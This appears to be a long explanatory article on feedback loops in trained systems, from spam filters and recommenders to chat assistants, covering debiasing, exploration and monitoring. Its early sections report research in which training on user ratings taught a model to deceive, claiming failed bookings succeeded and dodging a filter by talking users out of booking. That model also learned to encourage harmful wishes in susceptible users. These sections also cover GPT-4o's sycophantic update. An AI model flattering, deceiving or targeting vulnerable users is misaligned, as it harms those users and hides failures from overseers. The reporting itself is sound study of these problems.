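| Advice on a risky action | The good experience they had after taking the action | To leave out the dangers |
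| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree with even extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar results with Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large.

Only the third setting closely matches the idea that changed users score better. Its simulated users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as smoking for the first time. If the assistant's reply led them to do it, they enjoyed it and gave better ratings later in the conversation. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic. In the other settings, the model mostly learned to give replies that earned a good rating immediately. Those replies could be harmful without changing what the user wanted.

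### Two users in a hundred

In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that most users rewarded good advice. The rest, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes. Even when these made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else suitable advice.

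In a simplified case, 98% of users approve only of good advice and the other 2% approve only of replies that encourage their harmful wishes. A model that always gives good advice then gets 98% approval, and one that always encourages harmful wishes gets 2%. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets 100% by giving each group the replies it prefers. Training therefore rewards the model for using any clue about who is susceptible. The result did not depend on telling the model outright that these users were gullible.

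Such behaviour is difficult to detect. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations will include an average of two with susceptible users, and there is a 13% chance that it will include none. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language use general questions that may contain no clues that a user is susceptible. The models trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on those tests.

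The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harm, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those scores might have concluded that the problem was solved.

Next, they used a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from learning to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter was less likely to remove those conversations, and users still rated them better than an admission of failure.

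The researchers also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful replies as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the situation. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't show that the model intended to manipulate anyone. It does suggest that reading the reasoning would be an unreliable way to catch harmful replies.

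The study's main weakness is that the researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real people sometimes do the same, which is plausible. They also point to a study with human participants by Wen and colleagues (2024), in which training on human feedback led models to mislead their raters on factual and coding questions. But neither study shows how often a deployed assistant learns to target susceptible users.

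### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real assistant became worse after its developer gave users' ratings more influence. OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

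OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback. On 2 May, the company gave a more specific explanation. It trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for things like correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI believed that these changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

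Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the new version because the trial users had reacted well, and later called that decision wrong.

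The trial wasn't an independent check on the training, because both relied partly on the same ratings. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them more and then do well in a trial that counts the same kind of ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

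This episode is good evidence that users' ratings can make a deployed model more sycophantic, although OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and had changed several things at once. It doesn't show a complete feedback loop, because it lasted only days and OpenAI didn't report that the flattering model had changed users in a way that led them to give higher ratings.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, argued that training on thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI kept using feedback but chose to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. This might help if people eventually tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But it could make things worse if flattery gradually makes people more dependent on the assistant and they report being satisfied, because training would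 then reward the dependence.

### What flattery does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. Those who received sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies higher, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

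Flattery therefore changed people's judgement and earned better ratings in the same experiments. But people may have given better ratings in response to the flattery itself, in which case they would have done so even if their judgement had not changed. People who are willing to use a model again also may not return to it.

A longer experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to a flattering or a neutral assistant for several weeks, then give everyone the same mixture of flattering and neutral replies to rate. If the first group had developed a stronger preference for flattery, that would supply the missing evidence for the loop, because its ratings would train the next model to flatter more.

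Flattery also remains common in some kinds of conversation. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, the company's assistant, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. An overall average can therefore hide higher rates on particular subjects, though these figures don't show whether training on ratings caused the flattery.

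### Is there really a problem?

The case against worrying about these incentives is that little harm has been traced to them. In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* that recommenders optimise for clicks and viewing time rather than what users really value. They claimed that the resulting products were extremely addictive and damaged relationships, thinking and politics.

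Vendrov and Nixon also tried to estimate how much people lose to poor recommendations. People spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time per year. If better recommendations would make that time 1% more valuable, people lose the equivalent of a million years of healthy life annually with the current ones. But the 1% was a guess, and they acknowledged that the total could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

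A commenter named Rohin examined the four sources for the claims of harm and found them unconvincing. Two were news articles, one covered people's beliefs about Facebook's algorithm, and one was about the effect of phones on thinking, which could have come from email as much as from recommenders. He was unsure whether recommenders caused a major problem. In 2021, the essay's writers added a note conceding that the evidence of concrete harm was "quite weak and speculative".

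An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender raised a different objection. He didn't know how to measure whether a recommender served its users' interests, but he was certain that people preferred Netflix's recommendations to random ones. Another commenter was less sure and had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they led to watching more than the commenter wanted. The problem of successive preferences can arise within a single evening, since someone who clicks on the next video may regret it an hour later.

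The sceptics also doubted that recommenders plan ahead. One of the essay's writers replied that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour to increase a reward, can produce complex new sequences of actions. A sceptical commenter answered that most such systems are better understood as repeating whatever worked in the past.

Krueger and colleagues showed that a system doesn't need to plan to learn this behaviour. In their first test, a learner with no ability to plan acquired it because the outer process kept copying whichever learners scored best. Copying the best scorers is enough if changing people helped them score well.

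A stronger reason for doubt is that the benefit of changing people may be too small or too slow to affect training. The experiments on X found only modest changes in opinion over one to seven weeks, and a recommender would gain from such changes only if they also increased engagement. Suppose one version of an assistant changes its users in a way that raises their approval from 50% to 50.1%. In a trial with 10,000 people in each group, chance differences would usually be much larger than that. To detect the difference reliably, a company would need about four million people in each group, assuming one rating per person. A small company would therefore have little chance of selecting for the effect. A service with 500 million weekly users could select for it without knowing why that version scored better.

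Attempts to fix the problem can also do harm. One sceptical commenter imagined a company that trains its recommender on people's considered judgements instead of their clicks. If people said they wanted only worthwhile videos, the service might remove everything fun. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a partial fix could leave a problem that was harder to detect. This later happened when Williams and colleagues filtered the booking assistant's training data.

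The GPT-4o update is partial evidence against the claim that these incentives are only theoretical, since a large company trained a model on users' approval, made it worse, and released it because users approved. It doesn't resolve the sceptics' point about lasting changes in people. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The lack of evidence is therefore weak reassurance, especially since the companies that could run the experiments have little commercial reason to publish an unwelcome result.

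## How can training data be collected so that the loop does not bias them?

Google's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide for engineers by Martin Zinkevich, recommends using held-out traffic to learn about the mail that a spam filter blocks. The email provider delivers a random 1% of all messages, regardless of how the filter classifies them, and uses them as training data. A filter that used to block 75% of spam still blocks at least 74%. Because the held-out messages are a random sample, retraining on them doesn't cause inversion.

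Users notice the held-out spam more as the filter improves. The table shows what happens to 10,000 spam messages when the provider holds out 1% of traffic.

| Share of spam the filter blocks | Spam that gets through anyway | Extra spam from held-out traffic | Increase in inbox spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2,500 | 75 | 3% |
| 95% | 500 | 95 | 19% |
| 99% | 100 | 99 | 99% |

This is probably why Google calls the method less viable for filters that block 95% or more. The guide suggests that a provider with such a filter could hold out 0.1% or even 0.001% of traffic just to measure the filter, for which 10,000 examples are enough. If a filter gets 2% of them wrong, its true error rate is probably between 1.7% and 2.3%. But if the provider holds out only 0.001% of traffic, collecting 10,000 examples takes a billion messages.

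A sample large enough to measure a filter's performance may still be too small to improve the filter. In the earlier example, the filter junked 50 legitimate messages out of 10,000. A held-out sample of 10,000 would contain only about 50 of these mistakes, which may have little in common.

### Asking volunteers

Delivering a message doesn't guarantee a label, because most users report nothing. According to *Personalized Spam Filtering for Gray Mail*, Microsoft's Hotmail service polled over 200,000 volunteers daily about messages chosen at random from their incoming mail, including those bound for the junk folder or deletion. Each volunteer received a special copy of the message and marked it as good or spam.

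*Feedback loop for spam prevention*, a Microsoft patent filed in 2003, describes a system that chooses messages to poll users about before the spam filter labels them, so that the filter does not influence the sample. The system delivers these messages even if the filter then labels them as spam. The patent describes this as better than the common practice of using the filter's verdicts as labels until a user overrides them.

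Some volunteers may vote carelessly, and spammers may volunteer in order to mislead the filter. To detect them, the patent proposes sending test messages whose correct label is already known. Another check is to train a filter on other people's votes and see how often a volunteer disagrees with it. But removing everyone who disagrees would be a mistake, because people want different mail. In Hotmail's data for April and May 2007, about 8% of messages belonged to mass mailings that between 20% and 80% of the polled recipients called spam.

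Hotmail's sample wasn't fully random either, although internal studies found that it reasonably approximated the mail users received. Each volunteer got at most one request a day. If one volunteer receives five messages a day and another receives 100, a message to the first is 20 times as likely to enter the sample. Engineers could correct for this by giving each of the second volunteer's answers 20 times the weight of the first's. Weighting can't correct for the mail that Hotmail deleted immediately because it came from known spammers, since that mail could never enter the sample.

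### Weighting by the chance of being seen

The correction for busy volunteers is an example of inverse propensity weighting. In general, suppose there are N cases. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss on case i, such as 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let πᵢ be the probability of observing that case, and let Oᵢ be 1 if someone observes it and 0 if nobody does. The estimated average loss is

(1/N) × the sum of Oᵢ × ℓᵢ/πᵢ over all cases.

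Because Oᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ, the average value of Oᵢ/πᵢ is 1, so the expected value of the estimate is the true average loss. Google recommends the same weighting to teams with more data than they can use. If they keep a random 30% of the examples, they should give each one a weight of 10/3.

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications. It lends to everyone its model expects to repay, and to a random 5% of the others.

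| Model's prediction | Applicants | Model's true errors | Chance of a loan | Errors the bank sees | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will repay | 6,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Will default | 4,000 | 1,600 | 0.05 | 80 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,900 | | 380 | | 1,900 |

The bank makes 6,200 loans and sees 380 errors, an apparent error rate of 6.1%. The weighted total gives the true rate of 19%. The bank can use the same weights to train its next model, so that the 200 people it would normally have refused represent all 4,000.

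The table shows average results, and a single estimate can be far off if some of the probabilities are tiny. Suppose one applicant had a 0.001 chance of a loan, and the model was wrong about that person. The bank will almost certainly refuse, and the person will add nothing to the estimate. But one time in a thousand the bank lends, and the person then counts as 1,000 errors and raises the estimate from 19% to 29%.

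The person's contribution averages one error, which is correct, but its variance is (1 − π)/π, or 999. For a misjudged applicant with a 5% chance of a loan, the variance is only 19. If all 4,000 applicants in the second row had a 0.1% chance, the standard deviation of the estimated error rate would rise from 1.7 to 12.6 percentage points.

### Clipping the weights

Engineers often limit very large weights, a practice called clipping. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), Léon Bottou and colleagues set every weight above a chosen limit to zero. If the bank did this to the applicant with a weight of 1,000, its estimate would be too low by 0.01 percentage points on average, but the estimate could no longer jump by ten points.

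Clipping does more damage if it removes a whole group. With a limit of 10, the bank would discard all the loans with a weight of 20, and its estimate would fall to 3%. The bank can detect this problem by dividing the total of the weights by the number of applicants. The result should be about 1, but after clipping it is only 0.6. The estimate therefore leaves out 40% of applicants, and the true error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 43%.

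Bottou and colleagues use this range to decide what to do next. If the range is wide, the engineers need to randomise more. If it is narrow but the estimate still varies a lot by chance, they can collect more data in the same way.

If the bank never lends to people its model rejects, it has no such loans to weight, and the estimate stays at 3% however many people apply.

### Recording the random choice

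The weights are most reliable when engineers make the random choice themselves and record its probability. Bottou and colleagues did this with advertisements on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Thresholds called reserves determined whether an advertisement appeared prominently or at the side of the page. For each page, the system multiplied these reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and was between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers collected data on 22 million pages over five weeks.

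They could then estimate what would have happened with other reserves, by giving each page a weight of

probability of its random number under the proposed setting ÷ probability under the actual setting.

To estimate the effect of reducing the reserves by 18%, for example, a page with a random number of 0.6 counts about 2.2 times, and one with 1.5 counts about 0.3 times. The researchers checked their estimates by reducing the reserves by about 18% on separate traffic, and the results matched closely. Compared with normal traffic, the randomisation slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

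Researchers can use the same data to answer many other questions, such as what would happen if each type of search had its own reserve. With ordinary experiments, every new proposal would need its own test.

However, the estimates leave out how users and advertisers would react to the change. If Bing showed more advertisements, people might learn to ignore them and advertisers might change their bids. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend also tracking signs of dissatisfaction, such as people's ratings of how relevant the advertisements are.

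### Correcting a recommender that keeps retraining

A recommender's probability of suggesting each item changes every time it is retrained. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) shows how to keep track of these changes. In their model, past data affect the next recommendations only through the recommender's current estimates of people's tastes. The company has these estimates, so it can calculate the probability of each recommendation and weight the resulting rating by the inverse of that probability.

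This fails if the recommender never shows the same film to a person twice, because the probability drops to zero after the first time. The researchers fill the gap with the rating from the earlier round, which is valid only under three assumptions:

- The recommender must have had some chance of showing each film to each person at some point.
- Recommending a film to someone must not affect other people's ratings, or that person's ratings of other films, in the same round.
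- People's ratings of a film must not depend on when they see it.

In a simulation with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the correction reduced the average squared error of the predicted ratings from 2.001 to 1.818, compared with 1.896 for the best earlier method. But the simulation was unusually favourable, because a user's 100 top-ranked items were only ten times as likely to be chosen as the other unseen ones, whereas a real recommender that always shows its five best guesses gives most items no chance of being chosen.

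In two other simulations, the correction also made predictions more accurate, though training on randomly chosen items usually worked better. Krauth and colleagues expected the correction to make different people's recommendations less alike. It did so in one simulation, but in the other, both the correction and training on random items made them more alike. A feedback loop can therefore sometimes make different people's recommendations less alike.

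### When the probabilities are guesses

Many companies have no record of the probabilities and must estimate them. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several correction methods on three public data sets. Each includes people's reactions to randomly chosen items, so they can be used to test how well a model predicts taste when no recommender has selected the items. The table shows how often each model ranked an item that a user liked above one the user didn't.

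| Data | No correction | Inverse propensity weighting, estimated probabilities | ConAlign, trained partly on random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coats | 66.5% | 67.4% | 68.6% |
| Songs | 64.6% | 64.4% | 68.4% |
| Short videos | 56.2% | 54.2% | 63.7% |

Weighting with estimated probabilities improved predictions only for the coats and made them worse for the videos. The comparison with ConAlign is not entirely fair, because ConAlign had more data, but it suggests that a small random sample helps more than a clever correction without one.

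Engineers at YouTube Music had even less success with inverse propensity weighting. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports that it made training unstable, even with clipping, so they never tried it on listeners. They had based the weights on the model's predicted click rates instead of the probability that the app would show each song, which may partly explain the failure.

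### Position as an input

People are more likely to click on whatever comes first. Suppose 12% of viewers click on a song at the top of a page and 6% click on one in fifth place. If songs get three times as many clicks at the top as in fifth place, the first song would get only 4% in fifth place, so the other song is the better recommendation. A model that ignores position would keep the first song at the top, where it would collect more clicks.

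Google's guide recommends giving the model each item's position as an input during training. When the model is in use, it has to score items before their positions are known, so engineers leave the position out or enter the same default for every item. The guide also advises making the score a sum of two parts, one for position and one for everything else, so that the position part is easy to remove.

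This method can attribute clicks to a song's position when people clicked because they liked the song. The previous model put songs at the top because it predicted that people would like them. If being first rather than fifth multiplies the click rate by only 1.5, the first song would have had a click rate of 8% in fifth place and should stay ahead. The service could measure the effect of position by showing a few lists in random order.

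Ranganathan and colleagues tested a position correction on YouTube Music's homepage for two weeks. Listeners' engagement with music they hadn't played before rose by 4.7%, but engagement with music released in the past week fell by 3.4%. New releases by popular artists had benefited from the bias that the correction removed, and the correction gave the model no new information about those releases. The correction also changed the range of the model's scores, so the engineers would have had to readjust other parts of the system that used those scores.

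### Exploration in live products

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service, has made random recommendations a permanent part of its feed. Zhang and colleagues, who work there, explain that each time the system builds a feed, it has a small fixed chance of inserting a random video at a random position. The system tags people's reactions to these videos and stores them separately from the ordinary viewing records.

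One part of ConAlign trains on the ordinary records, and the part that ranks videos trains on the random ones. Because random data are scarce, the second part also uses what the first has learned. Training pulls the second part towards the first, but only on examples that the first predicts better. In the test with songs, removing this pull lowered the model's accuracy on songs that users had chosen for themselves from 65.4% to 62.9%.

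In a live test on 10% of traffic, ConAlign increased the number of daily users by 0.069% (95% interval 0.01% to 0.13%). The number of subjects people showed interest in rose by 0.097%, and watching time didn't change significantly. Zhang and colleagues consider the gain in users important for a mature service, but these effects are too small to suggest that people had been missing much that they wanted under the old model. The test also compared complete ranking models, so it doesn't measure any harm to viewers from the random videos themselves.

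YouTube Music tried a more targeted approach, promoting items whose predicted click rates were most uncertain. Engagement with music released in the past day rose by 7.75%, with no significant change in overall homepage engagement, although the variety of artists fell by about 1%. But engagement with those releases rose by 5.3% even when the engineers trained the model to estimate its uncertainty and then ignored the estimates. Exploration may therefore account for only a small part of the 7.75%, though the engineers can't fully explain the 5.3% rise.

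A simpler rule that promoted all recent releases had no lasting effect. The releases appeared more often for a few days, but many people didn't click on them, and retraining and other parts of the loop then pushed them back down.

Companies can also use data that their recommendations did not prompt. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) describes a service that suggests conversation starters and also learns from the queries people write themselves. In a live test, learning from these queries increased the number of different suggestions shown by 30.65% and the number of days on which people used the service by 0.04%. More variety doesn't prove that the suggestions were better. Earlier suggestions may also have influenced the queries people write themselves.

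Live tests can also misjudge the value of exploration. Zheng and Zhao (2025) point out in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that a new model tested on a small group relies on data that the existing system has shaped. In their experience at the games platform Roblox, such tests often favour the existing system. If both versions train on the same records, the old one also benefits from whatever the new one discovers. One possible correction, cited in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025), is to weight each record by the probability that a particular version produced it.

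### Who pays for exploration?

In the bank example, 120 of the 200 people who received random loans defaulted. If a default costs the bank $5,000 and a repaid loan earns it $500, the bank lost $560,000 on those loans. The 120 borrowers are also worse off, since they now have debts they can't pay. The bank might still find a group of reliable borrowers among the people it used to refuse, but that wouldn't help the people who defaulted.

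Exploration costs less if it focuses on cases where the model is unsure, as some methods for one-sided feedback do. The bank could lend to a random 20% of applicants just below its cutoff and 1% of those far below it. It would need to record these probabilities to weight the results correctly. Each loan made at the 1% rate would get a weight of 100, which would make the bank's estimates for the riskiest applicants less precise.

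Some cases are too dangerous to explore. An email with a virus could do far more harm than ordinary spam, so *Feedback loop for spam prevention* proposes removing viruses from polling messages or discarding infected messages. If the provider discards them, their probability of observation is zero, and the sample can't be used to judge how well the filter handles them.

In medicine, that restriction can cover most of the cases that matter. A hospital can't randomly ignore warnings that patients are about to die to get unbiased training data. It can run a trial with patients' consent if doctors don't know which treatment is better. The hospital that offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival might be able to justify a trial for patients close to that cutoff, but the trial would provide little information about patients far from it.

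A police force could send a few patrols to randomly chosen districts, which would produce some records from places it rarely visits. But residents of the chosen districts might face more stops and searches, while people elsewhere might wait longer for help. Unlike Hotmail's volunteers, these people would not have agreed to take part.

### What random sampling can't repair

These methods correct selection effects but not labels that people copied from the model, so Hotmail's volunteers, for instance, need to vote on each message without seeing how the filter classified it.

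These methods also can't recover preferences that have already changed, because even a random sample measures only what people like now. The correction by Krauth and colleagues could be misleading here, because it assumes that people's reactions stay the same over time and may combine ratings from before and after the change.

To learn what a listener used to like, a music service would need records from before it started making recommendations. Even with those, playing the old favourites again might not make the listener enjoy them.

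## How can a failing loop be detected and stopped?

Engineers can catch some failing loops before release without labelling any messages. They run the new and old models on the same random sample of ordinary cases and count how often they disagree.

Two spam filters that are each wrong on at most 2% of mail can disagree on at most 4%, because at least one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any number of classes. An inverted filter disagrees with its predecessor on every message. In a random sample of 1,000 messages, two good filters will disagree on at most about 40, allowing for chance variation, so an alarm set at 60 disagreements would rarely go off by mistake and could not miss an inversion.

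The test also catches less complete failures. When the engineers in the earlier example kept only 2% of the correctly sorted mail, the new filter junked everything, so it disagreed with the old one on 61% of messages. The old filter was wrong on only 2% of messages, so the new one was wrong on at least 59%.

Good models can disagree more than their accuracy suggests. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models, one right 90% of the time and the other 91%, that could disagree on anything from 1% to 19% of cases. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained the same network several times on CIFAR-10, changing only random choices such as the starting parameters. Each version was right on nearly 92% of the test pictures, but two versions disagreed on about 8% on average. Even when the researchers fixed all those choices, versions trained on graphics chips disagreed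 on 3.7% of the pictures. Engineers therefore need to know how much two versions normally differ before they decide how large a difference should trigger an alarm. Google recommends comparing versions before any user sees the new one, and checking that a model compared with itself shows little or no difference.

A large disagreement can also mean that the new filter is better, for instance if it catches a new spam campaign that the old one was missing. With only two classes, exactly one filter is right about each disputed message. People can label 100 randomly chosen disputed messages, and the filter that is right on more of them is probably the better one. In the inversion example, the old filter would be right on about 98 of them.

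Comparing a new mail filter with the one it replaces can miss a failing loop. If the new filter was trained on the old one's classifications, the two may agree perfectly, including on their mistakes. Small changes can also add up. If each monthly version differs from the last on 1% of mail, the filter could differ from the original on 24% after two years without triggering an alarm. Comparing each version with a stored one from a year or two earlier would reveal the accumulated change.

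### A test set outside the loop

User corrections are messages that the old mail filter sorted wrongly, so a new filter that reversed every decision would get a perfect score on a test set made only of corrections. Adding some ordinary mail to the test set may not be enough to make the reversed filter score lower than the old one. If 60% of the test messages are corrections and the old filter sorted the rest correctly, the reversed filter scores 60% and the old filter scores 40%.

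On 1,000 messages chosen at random from all incoming mail, the old filter classifies about 980 correctly and the inverted one about 20. Even 20 random messages would probably be enough to tell them apart, since the inverted filter has less than a one in a thousand chance of getting more than three right. Smaller declines are harder to detect. With a sample of 1,000 messages, a filter with a true error rate of 2% can have a measured rate between about 1.1% and 2.9% by chance.

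The sample has to include junked mail, as Hotmail's polling did. Engineers should also keep the sampled messages, and near-identical copies of them, out of the training data. Otherwise a filter could do well on the sample by memorising the messages.

A fixed test set lets engineers compare this year's spam filter with last year's, but its spam gradually becomes outdated. Google advises testing on data from after the training period, so a model trained on data up to 5 January should be tested on data from 6 January onwards. A team can use both kinds of test.

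An average can hide a failure that affects only some people. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017), a checklist based on experience at Google, warns that overall accuracy might rise by 1% while accuracy for one country falls by 50%. It suggests setting limits for each group, such as an error rate that is below 5% and has risen by less than one percentage point since the previous release. One team interviewed for the paper realised only when asked that it had no way to notice poor predictions confined to a single country.

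Machine-made training labels can be useful when people independently judge the resulting model. Another team in the same interviews had data too varied for people to label, so it wrote a simple set of rules and trained a model on the rules' answers. Human raters consistently preferred the model's answers to those of the rules. The team could learn this only because the raters' judgements didn't come from the rules.

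### Releasing to a few users first

A stored test set cannot show how people will react to a new model. Breck and colleagues recommend giving a new model a small share of traffic while the old one handles the rest, and increasing the share if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a service sorts a million messages a day and releases an inverted filter that misplaces 98% of the messages it sorts. If the filter receives 1% of traffic, it misplaces 9,800 messages on the first day instead of 980,000. Because both filters run at the same time, a sudden wave of spam affects both and does not make the new one look worse.

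This staged rollout won't reveal a loop that needs scale or time to develop. With 99% of traffic still going through the old model, most of the new training data reflects the old model's decisions. Google describes a hypothetical app store that replaces its search system with one that ranks each app by its past clicks for the same search. The two systems look nearly identical in tests, but new apps never appear under the new one because they have no past clicks. Google says the only way to learn how such a system behaves in the long run is to train it solely on data gathered while it was live, which is very difficult.

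The evidence for staged rollouts is mainly that engineers use them. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams at Google, many of which called staged rollouts a key part of their testing. The method caught models that wouldn't load or had numerical faults. But teams mostly used it because their release software made it easy. One team without such software found its only attempt so painful that it vowed never to try again. The interviews didn't measure how many harmful releases the method prevented, or whether any of those releases involved feedback loops.

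### Keeping some users outside the loop

To detect slower effects, a service can keep a random group of users on a separate system for months or years. Services monitor some experiments for long periods because shorter ones can't reliably show whether an effect lasts (*Understanding Longitudinal Dynamics of Recommender Systems with Agent-Based Modeling and Simulation*, 2021). For example, customers might at first buy more of what a shop recommends simply because recommendations are persuasive.

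Short tests can also give the wrong answer because different kinds of users leave at different rates. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) analyses this problem. Suppose a service gains 1,000 devoted users a month and keeps 98% of its devoted users each month. It also gains 10,000 casual users a month and keeps half of its casual users each month. Its audience then settles at 50,000 devoted and 20,000 casual users. A new recommender raises monthly retention to 54% for casual users but lowers it to 97% for devoted users.

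| | Devoted users | Casual users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 50,000 | 20,000 | 70,000 |
| After 1 month | 49,500 | 20,800 | 70,300 |
| After 4 months | 48,088 | 21,591 | 69,679 |
| In the long run | 33,333 | 21,739 | 55,072 |

A one-month experiment would favour a recommender that eventually costs the service a fifth of its audience.

If the separate group's recommender never changes, it will have no data on new songs, and the comparison will mix the effect of the loop with the effect of an outdated model. Retraining it as often as the main recommender, using data that the main recommender didn't influence, would be fairer but cost more. New users are better suited to the group than existing ones, whose tastes the service may already have changed.

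Even a well-designed comparison group, like the experiments on X, can miss a change that reaches everyone, such as musicians writing songs to suit the main recommender. Support for long-lived comparison groups comes mostly from reasoning and simulation rather than published examples of such groups exposing a failing loop.

### Alarms, and what silences them

Once a model is live, engineers can set automatic alarms on its behaviour. The table shows what different alarms would measure for the working spam filter and three failed ones, per 10,000 messages, if users report 30% of the spam in their inboxes. In the last row, the new filter has learned to junk only the campaign that hid its text in images.

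| Filter | Disagrees with the old filter | Share of mail junked | Spam reports | Right on random mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 0% | 39% | 45 | 98% |
| Inverted | 100% | 61% | 1,155 | 2% |
| Junks everything | 61% | 100% | 0 | 40% |
| Junks one campaign | 40.5% | 1.5% | 1,155 | 61.5% |

An alarm should respond to a sudden fall in reports as well as a rise, or it would miss the filter that junks everything. The share of mail junked is also useful, but it wouldn't always reveal an inverted filter. If the old filter junked exactly half of all mail, an inverted one would too.

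Both alarms can miss a slow decline. If missed spam doubles from 150 messages to 300, but some users have given up on reporting it and the share reported halves from 30% to 15%, the number of reports stays at 45. The filter then looks stable even though it is getting worse. Breck and colleagues suggest periodically paying people to label a sample of live cases, which doesn't depend on users' willingness to report.

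They also advise watching for slow declines as well as sudden ones. An alarm that allows the error rate to rise by one percentage point a month would not go off if the rate rose by 0.9 points every month, or almost 11 points in a year. Comparing the current rate with the rate at launch would reveal the rise, but the labels used to measure errors must come from outside the loop. In the simulated hospital, the false positive rate measured from the altered records stayed at 20% while the actual false positive rate climbed.

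For a recommender, engineers can set an alarm on the variety of what people see or choose. Suppose ten customers each buy one book, all different. A year later, all ten buy the same five books. Each customer's choices are more varied, but the number of different books sold has fallen from ten to five. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found that individual variety rose while collective variety fell in simulated shopping.

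*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) found that individual variety consistently fell over time when the share of choices influenced by recommendations stayed fixed. Changing that share mainly altered the starting level of variety. An alarm should track both kinds of variety over time, because comparing two services at one moment could suggest the opposite trend. The alarm would still miss a listener whose taste had moved from varied jazz to equally varied heavy metal.

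### Going back to an earlier model

When an alarm goes off, the quickest response is usually to restore an earlier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Breck and colleagues recommend practising this in normal conditions, before an emergency requires it.

Restoring the model doesn't remove the data that the bad one produced. Suppose an inverted filter runs for one day, users correct a tenth of its 9,800 mistakes, and the engineers treat every uncorrected message as correctly sorted. That adds 8,820 wrong labels to the log, as many as 49 normal days would add at 180 a day. If the log records which model handled each message, the engineers can leave that day out of the next training set.

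Some effects on people will also remain. On X, people kept following accounts that the algorithmic feed had led them to follow, even after it was switched off. Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, built a model with hysteresis, meaning its state depends on its history as well as its current settings. In their model, long use of recommendations could make a few items extremely popular. If real services behave the same way, returning to an earlier recommender won't restore the variety lost since it was replaced.

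### Slowing the loop down

Smaller updates can stop a loop from oscillating, but they only delay a runaway loop. Less frequent updates give engineers more time to notice a problem. They also give a bank more time to see whether borrowers repay, because a model it retrains weekly will go through about 50 versions before anyone finishes repaying a one-year loan. But models can also go too long without an update. Google says that spam models need updating at least daily, and that its Play Search model could cause harm in under a month without an update.

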